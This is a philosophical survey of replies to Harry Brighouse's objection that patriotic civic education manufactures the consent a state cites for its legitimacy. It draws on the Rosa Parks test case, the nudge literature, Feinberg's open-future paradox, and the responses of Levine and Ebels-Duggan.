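# Replies to the manufactured-consent objection to patriotic civic education

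## The objection and the premises each reply denies

Patriotic civic education is state-mandated teaching meant to make pupils love their country and support its institutions. In the United States it includes the Pledge of Allegiance, a promise of loyalty to the flag and the republic that children recite at the start of the school day, and history lessons that centre on national heroes. Many states that teach this way also hold that their right to rule comes from the consent of the people they govern, who include the adults these pupils become. According to the manufactured-consent objection, a state that has trained its citizens to support it cannot cite their support as the source of its right to rule.

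Harry Brighouse (1998) worked the objection out in detail in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, and Brighouse (2006) put it more plainly for general readers in *On Education*. Between the two books, after the attacks of September 2001, legislators across the United States made the Pledge of Allegiance a daily requirement in many schools. The law still lets any child stay silent, though some schools make that easier than others. Brighouse compares two announcements from real schools. In one, children heard that they could refrain, followed immediately by an order to stand and recite. In the other, they heard that America values liberty, that the Constitution protects refusal, and that those who wished to recite should please stand. Warnick (2023), in *Heroes, Patriotic Education, and the Shadows of History*, notes that the call to give children patriotic heroes has resurfaced in recent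 legislation.

### Legitimacy, justice and consent

In this debate, legitimacy means a state's moral right to rule. Sociologists who follow Max Weber use the word for a population's belief that its rulers have that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two senses. A successful loyalty campaign raises legitimacy in Weber's sense, and the dispute is about whether it can also contribute to legitimacy in the moral sense.

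Justice, unlike legitimacy, concerns how good a state's laws and institutions are, for instance whether they distribute liberties, opportunities and resources as they should. Someone can think the tax code unjust and still accept that the legislature had the right to pass it. Conversely, an occupying army might impose an admirable legal code on a country that never asked for one. Philosophers disagree about this second case. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, while John Simmons and Philip Pettit rest the two values on separate foundations, so that a just state may still lack the right to rule. Brighouse also treats them as independent, at least in principle. The objection needs this independence because it claims that the Pledge undermines legitimacy, not that it makes American law less just.

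That something else is consent. John Locke argued in 1690 that people are by nature free and equal, so no one can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Actual consent is agreement that citizens really give to the state's rule. Locke's critics, above all David Hume, replied that hardly any state began with such consent and that most began in violence. Locke had an answer of sorts in tacit consent, which a person supposedly gives by living in a country, but many later philosophers preferred to ask a different question. Immanuel Kant asked only whether everyone could have consented to a law. Rawls asked whether citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse the essentials of the constitution. Views of this type rely on hypothetical consent, the agreement that citizens would give if they were reasonable and informed. Simmons objects that this changes the subject.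 He thinks that showing a state is worth having does not show that it has authority over a particular person who never accepted it.

Brighouse requires both kinds of consent. A legitimate state must be one that citizens would accept if they were reasonable, informed and not too self-interested. That condition alone is too weak, because a state could meet it even if all its actual citizens rejected the state. So the state must also seek the actual consent of a majority, preferably a vast one. This actual consent must be free, and the rest of the argument depends on that requirement.

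Consent must be free because it matters as a way of giving people a say, through their own judgment, in what others may do to them. If the ruler has fixed that judgment beforehand, the ruler is in effect giving itself permission. Brighouse gives the example of a father whose daughter adores him without reserve. Her adoration would normally reflect well on him, but it doesn't if he won it by systematic deceit and manipulation, even though her feelings are just as strong.

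### The loyalty drug and the pantheon of heroes

Liberal principles of justice already forbid a government to secure agreement by persecuting everyone who withholds it, so no separate rule about consent is needed to rule that out. Brighouse therefore imagines a government that puts a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. If the drug is harmless and everyone keeps the same liberties, votes and income, principles of justice do not straightforwardly rule this out. Yet it would be absurd for the government to then hold a referendum and announce that the people had confirmed its right to rule.

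The fault lies in how the support came about. The drug works through a mechanism unrelated to whether the country's arrangements deserve support. The same dose in a tyrant's reservoir would produce the same support, so a visitor comparing the two populations could not tell from their loyalty which government was better.

The drugging of reservoirs is hypothetical, but Brighouse had in mind a real proposal by the political theorist William Galston. Galston had argued that a liberal state may teach children the virtues it needs to be stable, meaning that it can last because enough citizens comply with it and support it. Some of these virtues are mild, such as a willingness to live in peace with people who have different ways of life. Others are the work ethic, obedience to law, loyalty, and courage, which Galston defines as the willingness to fight and die for one's country.

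Galston thinks few people will ever come to hold the core commitments of a liberal society through rational inquiry, so teaching them has to be "far more rhetorical than rational". He expects serious research to vindicate complicated, revisionist accounts of the leading figures in American history, but he thinks schools should still teach a nobler and more moralizing version, with "a pantheon of heroes who confer legitimacy on central institutions". Levisohn (2003) traces the passage to a 1989 article. Galston adds that it is unrealistic to expect more than a few adults to move beyond the commitment these lessons produce.

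Brighouse argues that patriotic civic education reverses the direction of authority. The state's legitimacy is supposed to come from citizens' judgment, but here the state shapes that judgment through the heroes it gives them. Galston asks citizens to give up as much of their private conscience as the state needs to protect everyone's conscience. Citizens have to judge how much that is, but the state, which benefits if they give up more, has spent years shaping their judgment. The method makes this worse because it misleads future citizens about facts they would need to give informed consent.

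The objection can apply even to completely honest lessons if they aim at loyalty without inviting scrutiny of what they teach. Amy Gutmann, the other theorist Brighouse examines, wants schools to teach critical thinking, and her plan involves no doctored history. But she holds that children must acquire certain values before they can reflect on them. A child has to find bigotry repellent, for example, before arguments against it can have any effect. Brighouse accepts this point about child development but still finds the plan inadequate, because Gutmann's pupils learn to challenge particular demands that threaten democratic ideals while no one encourages them to question the ideals themselves.

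The objection is compatible with love of country. In *Is Teaching Patriotism Justified?* (2006), a blog post, Brighouse agrees that patriotic feeling is legitimate and can even help to develop a sense of justice. *On Education* describes patriotism as often an untaught response to a country's being lovable. That book also contains a separate complaint, that patriotic aims distort the teaching of history, which would be a fault whoever employed the teacher. Brighouse's consent objection is that consent is "manufactured not won" when the school is an agent of the state and the state stands to gain.

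### The argument in four premises

Brighouse does not number the steps of the argument. Laid out in order, they are these.

P1. A state is legitimate only if most citizens actually and freely consent to it.

P2. Consent is not free if the state produced it by means that would work whether or not the state deserved it.

P3. Patriotic civic education produces consent by such means.

P4. A state that can refrain from undermining its own legitimacy must do so.

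P2 and P3 together imply that citizens do not consent freely if they support the state because of their patriotic schooling. By P1, their consent cannot help make the state legitimate. A state that puts a whole generation through such schooling therefore undermines the consent it needs, and by P4 it must stop if it can.

P1 leaves out the hypothetical half of the view because the objection does not use it. P1 also sounds more absolute than necessary. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand the country's institutions critically, it would be nearly unattainable, because people are busy and not all of them are interested. Brighouse suggests treating legitimacy as a matter of degree, so that actual consent does more to legitimate a state when there are fewer barriers to giving it freely. On this reading, the argument has the same structure but a weaker conclusion, that a patriotic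 curriculum lowers a state's legitimacy without necessarily abolishing it.

P2 defines manufactured consent as consent produced by the power it is meant to justify, through means that would work whether or not that power deserved it. Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, defends a similar principle, which he calls the critical theory principle. Under it, accepting a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the principle as a ban on circular reasoning, in which power justifies itself by its own effects, and gives indoctrination through compulsory schooling as an example. Schooling is coercive, though it may seem gentler than policing, because, as Aytac notes, the state can compel parents to send their children.

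Williams thought the principle was sound and that the difficulty was in deciding what counts as "produced by" power in the relevant sense. The second half of P2 is one way of deciding. A state school that teaches children to read, and then teaches them the constitution alongside criticism of it, helps produce whatever they come to think of the constitution. But this method gives different results in different countries, because pupils taught this way are well placed to find out if their constitution is bad. Such teaching is therefore not objectionable under P2, which rules out only methods that would have worked just as well for a state that deserved no support.

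Some citizens who went through patriotic schooling would have supported the state anyway after careful thought, just as some of the people who drank the drug were already loyal. The premises do not settle whether the state produced these citizens' consent. Brighouse sometimes writes as if the schooling itself makes consent unfree. Elsewhere he argues that once the state has shaped its citizens' loyalties, nobody has good grounds for believing that they would have consented freely. The second claim is easier to defend but weaker, since it leaves open that the consent was sound all along.

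P3 depends more than the other premises on what happens in classrooms. It amounts to the claim that patriotic civic education is a form of conditioning, in which someone is caused to support the state in a way that bypasses their assessment of it. The history of American patriotic ritual gives P3 some support. Merry (2009), in *Patriotism, History and the Legitimate Aims of American Education*, recounts that Francis Bellamy, who wrote the Pledge in 1892, knew that children would seldom reflect on its words and relied on the power of ritual. In 1900 Charles Skinner, the school superintendent of New York State, published a 350-page *Manual of Patriotism* that recommended poems, songs and flag ceremonies. Skinner openly disagreed with the National Education Association, which held that patriotism should grow only from rational roots.

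So at least some of the people who designed these practices meant them to bypass assessment. But P3 also requires that the practices work, and Brighouse offers no measurements of how much adults' support for their institutions depends on what they recited at age seven.

P4 seems modest and is easy to overlook, but without it the objection implies nothing about what schools should do. P1 to P3 show only that a certain kind of support fails to legitimate the state. P4 includes the words "that can refrain" because no one has a duty to do the impossible. A defender of patriotic lessons who rejects only P4 can keep the lessons, but has not shown that the consent they produce is worth anything.

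### The Rosa Parks lesson

School lessons about Rosa Parks will serve as a test case for all the replies. In 1955 Parks, a black seamstress in Montgomery, Alabama, refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, and the protest that followed helped to start the modern civil rights movement. When Brighouse's daughter first heard the story at school, aged six, its heroine was a tired old lady who one day decided that she would not move. A best-selling American high school textbook likewise called her a "tired black seamstress". Brighouse points out that Parks was a political activist who had trained at the Highlander School, a centre for radical organizers. His Tes column for teachers, *Sentimental myths harm our history*, adds that the NAACP, the leading civil rights organization, had chosen someone with a reputation for integrity to break the law. The example depends only on Parks's training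 and years of activism, not on Brighouse's claim about the NAACP.

Suppose two pupils, Dana and Luis, learn different versions of the Rosa Parks story. In Dana's version, Parks is a decent, tired seamstress who has had enough, the country sees that she is right, and the law changes. In Luis's version, Parks is a trained activist, and he also learns about the long meetings, the leaflets, the door-knocking, and the strength of the resistance that made them necessary. Twenty years later, a pollster asks them whether the US Constitution deserves their support, and both say yes.

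Dana and Luis give the same answer, but by the standard of P2 their answers differ in standing. A teacher could tell a story like Dana's in almost any country that has ever corrected an injustice, however slowly or grudgingly, and it would warm children to their institutions there too. The story could be almost entirely true and still have this effect, because the teacher chooses what to leave out. Luis's lesson includes material that could have counted against the constitution, since it shows how much ordinary people had to do, and at what risk, before the law protected them. Luis might have concluded that a good constitution would not have made them do it. If he still supports the constitution, he does so having seen some of the evidence.

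The true story does not have to make anyone less patriotic. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic education who replied to Brighouse, finds it deeply moving, as an American patriot, that Parks trained at Highlander. The school's founder drew inspiration from the social reformer Jane Addams, whose father had been a follower of Abraham Lincoln. Levine considers this lineage more American than the cliché, and truer. If he is right, Luis may leave school loving his country more than Dana does. Dana's lesson would still be open to the objection, because P2 concerns only whether the method of winning citizens' love would have worked for a country that did not merit it, not how much they love their country.

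Either lesson might leave behind a disposition, a verdict or both. A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel, notice or act in certain ways, such as Dana's warmth towards her country or Luis's alertness to who does the organizing. A verdict is a person's judgment on a particular question, and the pollster collects verdicts on whether the state deserves support. A lesson given to a seven-year-old can hardly contain a verdict, and defenders and critics of patriotic education disagree sharply about how much a disposition formed at seven settles the verdict given at twenty-seven.

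Brighouse thought the objection left room for some civic education. To answer it, he would add autonomy-facilitating education, which gives pupils the skills to examine their commitments without pressing them to use those skills, and critical study of the values and institutions that the state wants them to support. Other replies reject the objection outright, so they must deny one of its premises.

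| Reply | Central claim | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every state shapes attitudes | No state can avoid influencing what its citizens think of it, so none can have a duty to avoid it | P4 |
| School is one influence among many | Families, churches, politicians and advertisers compete with the school, so it does not produce consent | P3 |
| Justice, not consent | A state earns the right to rule by being just, whatever its citizens have agreed to | P1 |
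| Dispositions, not verdicts | Schools form feelings and habits and leave the judgment of the state to the adult | P3 |
| Later scrutiny | Loyalty that began in conditioning becomes free once the adult has examined and endorsed it | P2 |
| Stability first | Free judgment needs a lasting political order, so a state may put its survival ahead of its legitimacy | P4 |

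## The reply that every state shapes its citizens' attitudes

Brighouse anticipates this reply and concedes a good deal to it. Even a state that abolished civic education in response to the manufactured-consent objection would probably still encourage consent in ways that bypass its citizens' assessment of it. It would still be the only body with the right to use force, and some of its just uses of force, such as locking up a murderer, would make people think better of it. It would still write the rules under which firms, clubs and churches operate, publish official reports and histories, and decide which days are holidays. An American child who never had a lesson about Rosa Parks would still get a day off school every January in honour of Martin Luther King. Even the state's guarantee of rights would encourage consent, because people whose rights it protects come to see themselves as bearers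 of rights and so become readier to support it.

Brighouse calls this weak conditioning and regards it as a predictable result of things a liberal state ought to do. Giving up civic education might therefore reduce the problem of legitimacy but would not remove it. Rawls had made a broader point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that a society's basic institutions shape its members' wants and aspirations and partly determine what sort of people they want to be. An economy, for instance, satisfies people's existing wants but also creates their future ones.

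If all this is true, it seems unfair to single out the states that use the Pledge. Under P4, a state must not undermine its own legitimacy if it can avoid doing so, and apparently no state can. This reply combines three arguments that need separate answers. The no-blame argument is that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot avoid. The no-baseline argument is that no unshaped person exists whose consent could serve as the standard. The vacuum argument is that if the state abstains, parents and markets will do the shaping.

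### Blame for the unavoidable

The first premise of the no-blame argument is that a state has a duty to avoid something only if it can avoid it. The second is that no state can avoid conditioning its citizens' consent. The conclusion is that no state has a duty to avoid such conditioning, so patriotic civic education, which is a form of it, violates no duty.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because they imply only that *some* conditioning is unavoidable. Similarly, every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk, but nobody infers that speed limits are unfair. P4 already allows for this with the words "that can refrain". A state can refrain from making six-year-olds recite the Pledge every morning, even though it cannot refrain from having courts that convict murderers.

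Economists and philosophers have had much the same argument about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people predictably without removing any options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), which imagines the director of a company cafeteria discovering that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She could choose the order she thinks best for her customers, choose at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Since she has to choose some order, Thaler and Sunstein suggest that she may as well choose the one that helps. Pension plans raise the same question. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employees were in the plan unless they opted out. They argue that neither default interferes more than the other, since the employer must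 have some rule and either rule affects what people do.

But even they make only limited use of the argument from inevitability. They ask separately whether a planner should "go beyond the inevitable", for example by moving the desserts to another part of the room so that diners have to get up and fetch them. They defend that step by arguing that some diners would welcome help in resisting temptation, not that the desserts had to go somewhere.

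Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that surroundings inevitably influence choices, but that paternalism and nudging are avoidable. The first claim is trivially true, and critics of nudging accept it. A government can avoid paternalism by deciding that improving people's diets is none of its business.

The no-blame argument is strongest when applied to the syllabus. A teacher with forty minutes for Rosa Parks must leave out most of her life, and no selection is neutral. But Dana's lesson about the tired seamstress and Luis's lesson about the trained activist would both fit into forty minutes, so the time limit doesn't force the teacher to omit the training, the leaflets and the resistance.

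### Aims and side effects

A defender might drop the claim that patriotic lessons are unavoidable and argue instead that they are no worse than the influences a state cannot avoid. The Martin Luther King Jr. holiday and the Pledge of Allegiance both warm people to the state. The defender could ask why it should matter that this is a side effect of the holiday but the purpose of the Pledge.

Liberals have relied on this distinction themselves. Rawls wanted schools to teach children about their constitution and their rights without promoting a liberal way of life. Brighouse quotes a passage in which Rawls considers the complaint that such lessons would promote one anyway, "in effect, though not in intention", and grants that this may be true for some pupils.

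The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch defended the distinction against Thaler and Sunstein in a 2010 essay, which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They agree that unavoidable shaping must be permissible and that people choose badly on their own, but hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". An employer who offers a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option. If she designs the plan around their inattention, she is trying to get a particular decision out of them, and to that extent the decision reflects her tactics as well as their judgment.

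Hausman and Welch anticipate the objection that purely rational persuasion may not exist, since a speaker's soft smile or air of authority may win us over when we think the argument did. They reply that someone who offers facts and valid arguments still has a hugely different aim from someone who sets out to exploit our weaknesses. Some of Luis's respect for the constitution may be due to his teacher's nice smile, but on their view this does not make his lesson equivalent to one designed to produce respect.

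Ivanković and Moles think this difference can almost disappear. Their cafeteria manager, Carolyn, can reliably predict how every possible layout will affect her customers, including the one she would get by changing nothing. When a disgruntled customer accuses her of manipulating him, she answers that she had to pick some layout and could not help knowing what it would do. Suppose her employers then sack her, staff who don't know the layout's effects happen to recreate it, and James, an equally expert successor, sees what it does and leaves it in place. If the customer has no complaint against James, it is hard to see what complaint he had against Carolyn. The case of Naïve Bill is different, because he knows the effects of only one arrangement, is eager to try it, and could have chosen not to use it. Pedersen (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *In Defense of Intentionally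 Shaping People's Choices*, which holds that because designers contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they are contributing to.

An education ministry could use Carolyn's defence only if it had a fairly good idea of how each available syllabus, including the one it would get by not thinking about loyalty at all, affects support for the state decades later. Ivanković and Moles limit their argument to cases where evidence is easy to get, the options are few and the effects are stable. Cafeterias and pension defaults fit that description well, but the effects of lessons at age seven on opinions at twenty-seven do not. A ministry that prescribes lessons about heroes because it expects them to inspire loyalty, with little idea of what any other syllabus would do, looks a lot more like Bill.

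A ministry that knew as much as Carolyn could not escape responsibility either. Ivanković and Moles hold that she must answer for the side effects she foresees as well as the effects she wants. If she puts iron-enriched food in the most prominent spot, she is accountable for the harm to customers with a disorder that makes iron dangerous. Treating aims and side effects alike can therefore make a state answerable for its holidays as easily as it can excuse the Pledge. Their argument is also explicitly neutral about content. It answers the complaint that somebody designed the layout, but not complaints about what the layout promotes. Unlike Carolyn, who gains nothing when a customer picks the apple, a state that promotes loyalty to itself stands to benefit.

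P2, in any case, concerns means and does not mention aims. Means fail its test if they would have worked whether or not the state deserved support, and that can be true even when the support is a side effect. A king who gives everyone a day off and free beer on his birthday, purely because he likes parties, will win affection whether his kingdom is good or bad. Conversely, a teacher may hope that pupils will come to respect the constitution and still give them everything they would need to reject it.

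The aim matters indirectly, because it affects how a school revises its lessons. Suppose the full story of Rosa Parks weakened pupils' attachment to the constitution. A school that aimed at accuracy would have no reason to change the lesson, but one that aimed at loyalty would have a reason to cut the leaflets and the resistance, and to keep cutting until the attachment recovered. Someone who keeps adjusting a method until it produces support will end up with one that produces support regardless of merit, which P2 condemns. Nobody adjusts murder trials in this way, and if somebody did, the trials' effects on attitudes would no longer be side effects.

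Hausman and Welch also suggest that citizens may find open coercion easier to monitor than nudges, according to socialscience.international's *Daniel Hausman*. By that measure the Pledge does better than Dana's lesson. Any parent can find out that children recite it, but a parent who learned the same story at school will not notice what is missing from the textbook.

### The missing baseline

The no-baseline argument is more fundamental because it casts doubt on whether the objection makes sense at all. To say that the state's influence made someone's consent unfree, we seem to need to compare what that person thinks with what they would have thought without any such influence. But anyone capable of judging a state got that capacity, along with a language and a first set of values, from other people, so there has never been an uninfluenced version of that person to use for the comparison.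 Either all consent is unfree, then, or the complaint about the state is empty.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, stated the underlying puzzle in a 1980 essay on children's right to an open future, and *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch 2014) sets it out. An adult needs an already formed self to determine her own life. She cannot have formed that self on her own, because she would have needed an earlier self to do it, and an even earlier self to form that one. Other people must therefore have first formed every self-determining adult, which seems to mean that no adult is really self-determining. A related puzzle is that parents are supposed to develop a child's interests for her own good, but what is good for her depends partly on which interests they choose to develop.

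In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) poses a dilemma about acquiring new values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, the person has hardly changed. If they are not, it is hard to see how the old self could have brought them about.

The debate over nudges has run into the same difficulty. Thaler and Sunstein considered letting planners copy whatever the majority would choose, but saw that this is circular if the majority's choice depends on the default. Sunstein (2024) holds that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves, then asks whether the judgment that counts is the one before the nudge or the one after it. Hausman argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that behavioural economics rules out appealing to people's "purified" preferences, because it finds that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives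 to purify. The same circularity arises with Dana, who had no view for us to consult at six. If we ask her at twenty-seven whether she minds having heard the simple version, she may say that it did her good, but the lesson helped to form the person who is answering.

Feinberg thought that his paradox exaggerated both how unformed a child is and how complete a person's character must be before the person can contribute to it. Even a baby has a temperament that its parents have to work with. The infant contributes a little to its own character, and the child it becomes contributes more. At each stage, the self that helps to make the next one is a product of outside influences and of an earlier, less complete self. Self-determination therefore grows gradually, and the regress does not arise.

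This answer also lets us judge an upbringing without relying on the idea of an unshaped person. We can ask whether it enlarges or shrinks the child's later part in its own formation. Murdoch adds that this part may shrink at each stage if parents override the child's own bent and keep out every influence but theirs. Other people formed both Luis and Dana, but their lessons are not equal, because his gives him material he can use to disagree with his teacher, while hers gives her a conclusion to be fond of.

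The reply doesn't refute P2, for a similar reason. P2 compares methods rather than people, so we can apply it without knowing what Dana would have thought if she had grown up without anyone's influence.

The no-baseline argument does weaken one of Brighouse's formulations. Against Galston, he asks what basis we have for thinking that citizens who learned the civic virtues as children would have supported the state "on the basis of their reason alone". If nobody ever judges by reason alone, this question has no good answer for any citizen of any state, including one whose schools do everything Brighouse recommends. He would do better to ask whether these citizens would have supported the state after an education like Luis's, since people with such an education could exist.

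### If the state abstains

People who make the vacuum argument accept that conditioning is bad and avoidable, but they say that someone else will do it if the state does not. A state that holds back therefore loses influence without making its citizens any freer. Murdoch quotes Galston as saying that families "cannot help shaping children in specific ways". Ivanković and Moles argue similarly that a government that gives up nudges will often leave people at the mercy of their own weaknesses, or of firms that exploit those weaknesses for profit.

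Brighouse agrees with much of this. Galston and Shelley Burtt, a political theorist who favours deference to religious parents, both play down the need to teach autonomy, arguing that secular mass culture reaches children anyway and that many of them leave their parents' faith. Brighouse answers that we cannot learn how people came to leave or stay by counting how many leave. Mainstream culture often attracts children by means that have little to do with reasons, so a child who adopts it may be no freer than one who never hears of it.

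However, he concludes that the state should equip children to examine both the life they would be leaving and the one that attracts them. The vacuum argument omits this option because it rests on the assumption that the state must either condition children itself or leave them to others who will. If advertisers play on Dana's feelings about the flag to sell trucks, that is a reason for her school to teach her how advertising works rather than to use the same technique on her first.

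Teaching of that kind has limits. Ivanković and Moles describe Jeff, a high school senior whose cafeteria puts up posters warning students how its layout affects them. For several days Jeff reads the posters and thinks about his lunch. Then final exams begin, he stops noticing the posters, and he goes back to eating whatever is in front of him. Attention is scarce, and no education will keep people alert to every influence on them. This counts against any promise to make citizens immune to conditioning, though it is hardly a reason to condition them further.

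It also matters who shapes citizens' attitudes, because the objection is about a state that produces the consent it then cites in its own favour. A truck company whose advertising makes Dana more patriotic has interfered with her judgment, but it does not claim that her patriotism gives it a right to rule her. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the state also writes the rules under which truck companies advertise. A government that let friendly broadcasters flatter it could not claim that it had played no part in shaping attitudes.

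### Legitimacy as a matter of degree

All three arguments are stronger if legitimacy is something a state either has or lacks. If any conditioning cancelled legitimacy, even weak conditioning would make every state illegitimate, and the objection would prove too much. Brighouse avoids this result by suggesting that legitimacy comes in degrees, determined by the barriers to free consent rather than the proportion of citizens who consent.

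In one hypothetical country, 95 per cent of adults support the constitution after being taught doctored history at school. In another, 60 per cent support it, and anyone who wanted to know the worst about it learned at school how to find out. Support is much higher in the first country, but by Brighouse's measure, consent does more to legitimate the second.

Low barriers require only that citizens have a realistic opportunity to think critically, not that every citizen does so. Brighouse lists some of what this opportunity requires. Pupils need a reasonably complete history that shows how hard it is to establish the facts and judge people's motives. They need to learn about rival ideologies, including some that are not liberal, so that citizens of a capitalist country know the socialist criticisms of it and citizens of a socialist country know the capitalist ones. They also need to know how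 political thinkers and actors have dealt with disagreement.

Some parents will object to schools that equip children to question what they learn at home, and may withdraw their own consent. One response he finds appealing is to put the children's interests first even if that means losing these parents' support. The state could then become more legitimate in one respect while having fewer supporters.

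The proposal distinguishes Dana's answer from Luis's, though the pollster records them as identical. Dana could go to a library and read about the Highlander School, but the story she was taught feels complete, and nothing in it suggests there is more to look up. Luis knows that people had to organise, and roughly what they were up against, so he has a starting point if he wants to argue against the constitution. He still faces some barriers, though lower ones than Dana's, because his teacher also chose what to leave out and he also had the day off in January. If one of Luis's classmates hears the same lesson and tells the pollster no, the country loses a supporter, but the consent of those who said yes is worth no less.

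The number of citizens who consent still matters. If a state had no barriers at all but only one citizen in ten supported it, most of its citizens would have freely refused their consent. Brighouse's earlier requirement that a state seek the consent of at least a majority therefore has to stay, and the barriers determine how much that consent is worth.

The proposal is also vague. Brighouse offers no way of weighing a dozen national holidays against one misleading textbook, so it is easier to use the proposal to rank two lessons that differ in one respect than to rank two countries. Merry (2018), in *Can schools teach citizenship?*, makes a related complaint about Brighouse's remedy, under which consent becomes authentic once people have given their values an appropriate degree of critical attention. Merry finds this standard imprecise and so low that nearly everyone would meet it. He also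 doubts that it escapes "the paradox of conditioned consent", since the state still instilled the values.

Merry is right that the remedy does not escape the paradox, in the sense that no remedy could produce consent that owes nothing to the state after weak conditioning. But if the question is one of degree, the remedy does not need to escape the paradox, and Dana's lesson can still be ranked below Luis's. Merry's point about the low bar is harder to answer. If nearly everyone passes, the scale will barely distinguish the states Brighouse wants to criticise from those he wants to praise.

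Differences of degree also affect what P4 can require of a state. A state that could lower a barrier to free consent has a reason to do so, and a stronger one where the barrier is high and easy to remove. Replacing Dana's lesson with Luis's would be very easy, while abolishing public holidays would be harder and achieve less. The height of Dana's barrier depends partly on what she hears from other people in the twenty years between the lesson and the poll.

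## The reply that school is one influence among many

Dana hears a great deal about her country between the lesson on Rosa Parks and the pollster's call, most of it from people other than her teachers. Peter Levine's 2006 answer to Brighouse starts from this fact. Levine agrees that constant vigilance is needed when a state uses its power over pupils to promote love of itself. But schools compete for pupils' attention with politicians, many of whom love to denounce the national government. Religious leaders teach that true sovereignty is God's, and advertisers would rather have children shopping than thinking about politics. Many teachers and administrators also have a low opinion of the national government. Levine concludes that there is little danger of brainwashing, and he thinks it is useful to give pupils an ideal that they and their teachers can argue with.

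Levine does not dispute P3's claim about the means that patriotic lessons use, but doubts its other claim, that those means produce much consent. If Dana supports the constitution at twenty-seven, after two decades of hearing from senators, preachers, advertisers and sceptical teachers, one story about a tired seamstress seems unlikely to be the cause.

A commenter on Brighouse's blog post took the point further, arguing that the national government does not really decide what schools teach in the United States, because states and localities control much of it and teachers have a lot of leeway. This helps the reply a little, but all fifty state governments can want pupils to love the same country, and each claims its own right to rule.

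Brighouse did not answer the point about monopoly directly. He thought the dominant kinds of patriotism in the two countries where he had lived were at odds with justice. Children absorb this patriotism from the rest of the culture, so a teacher who tries to instil a better kind may end up reinforcing the worse one. He cited American charity as an example of what patriotic feeling can sustain. In 2002, less than 2 per cent of tax-deductible donations went to organisations with a mainly international purpose. Levine, replying in the comments, agreed that this was a moral failing but feared that people without patriotism might care about neither foreigners nor their fellow citizens.

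Although this exchange is about justice rather than consent, Brighouse's worry assumes that the other influences on a child may push the same way as the school, which is a problem for Levine's reply. Levine partly concedes this. In the same comments, he observes that almost every American child hears a largely positive national story at school, from Pocahontas and Betsy Ross to Martin Luther King and Rosa Parks. He meant this as reassurance, since the teachers who tell the story do not slip into talk of a Great Leader. But it also suggests that the sceptical teachers he mentioned make little difference to what young children hear.

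### Five sources and one message

Suppose Dana learns about the constitution from five people: her teacher, her minister, a television presenter, her uncle and a scout leader. In one town, all five repeat the praise they read in the same government leaflet. In another, each of them has thought about the constitution separately. Three admire it, but the minister thinks it leaves too little room for God, and the uncle thinks rich men wrote it to protect their property. Levine's reply depends on the number of influences, which is the same in both towns.

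Suppose a person who looks into the matter independently will praise a good constitution 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time. If Dana starts out thinking her constitution is equally likely to be good or bad, one such person's praise should multiply the odds that it is good by 80/30, or about 2.7, which raises her confidence from 50 to about 73 per cent. Praise from five independent people multiplies the odds by 2.7 five times over and raises her confidence above 99 per cent.

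In the town with the leaflet, however, only the leaflet's author looked into anything. If the author did so honestly, Dana should stop at 73 per cent, but she will go to 99 if she doesn't know about the leaflet. If the government would have printed the same praise for any constitution, the praise isn't evidence either way, and Dana should still be at 50. P2 describes this last case. In the other town she ends up at about 61 per cent, because the two critics lower her confidence. She is less confident there, but she has heard objections to the constitution, and she would probably have heard more if it had been worse.

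Five independent people may well all praise a good constitution, so their agreement is a fault only if they would have praised a bad one too.

By this test, some of the rival influences Levine cites count for more than others. A politician who attacks the national government is addressing the relevant subject, but often does so in the name of the country. Levine points out that Woody Guthrie, Frederick Douglass, Ronald Reagan and J. Edgar Hoover all appealed to patriotic feeling and redefined it. Someone who listens only to such people will hear fierce disagreement about what America should do, but almost none about whether to love it. Advertisers are independent of the school, but they mostly talk about other things. An advertisement for trainers takes up time a child might have spent on patriotic songs, which gives her some protection, but it gives her no reason to doubt the constitution.

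Independence does not make anyone a good judge either. Five rivals might each try to win Dana over with music and slogans, and she might side with the loudest. Brighouse would find that regrettable, but his complaint about consent would not apply, because the state would not have determined the result.

### Ending the school's monopoly

Levine takes the existing variety of influences as given, but the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues in *Moral Education in the Liberal State* that the state should add to it by ending the monopoly of a single educational approach in the schools it sponsors. She starts from a modified version of Rawls's political liberalism, which holds that a state has strong reason to use its power only in ways it can justify to every reasonable citizen. Reasonable citizens, in her sense, value political cooperation with people whose convictions differ from theirs. They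 can accept a justification only if it does not require their own convictions to be false.

Ebels-Duggan considers four kinds of school. A school might teach children their parents' worldview and hide the others. It might teach the parents' worldview as the true or best one while teaching about the others. It might present many worldviews neutrally, or it might promote one that the state has picked. She argues that nobody can run the neutral school, which many liberals favour.

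Her example is a lesson on careers in a class that includes the children of pacifists. The teacher sides with the pacifists if she says that joining the army is wrong, but she sides against them if she presents it as one option among many and a matter of taste, because pacifists think that soldiering is forbidden. Reasonable people disagree about which matters are up to personal preference. The problem is worse with young children, who can hardly distinguish a teacher who is being even-handed from one who believes that all the options are equally good.

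Ebels-Duggan applies this to *Mozert v. Hawkins*, a 1980s Tennessee case. A school board had adopted a reading course meant partly to introduce children to various ways of life, and a group of Christian parents asked to opt out. Gutmann thought the parents objected to any contact with other beliefs, but they had said they would accept lessons about other beliefs if the teachers also taught that those beliefs were mistaken. Ebels-Duggan compares this with how we teach children about racism, which we explain without presenting it as one respectable opinion among several. On her reading, the parents objected that a supposedly neutral course was teaching their children to regard religion as a matter of taste.

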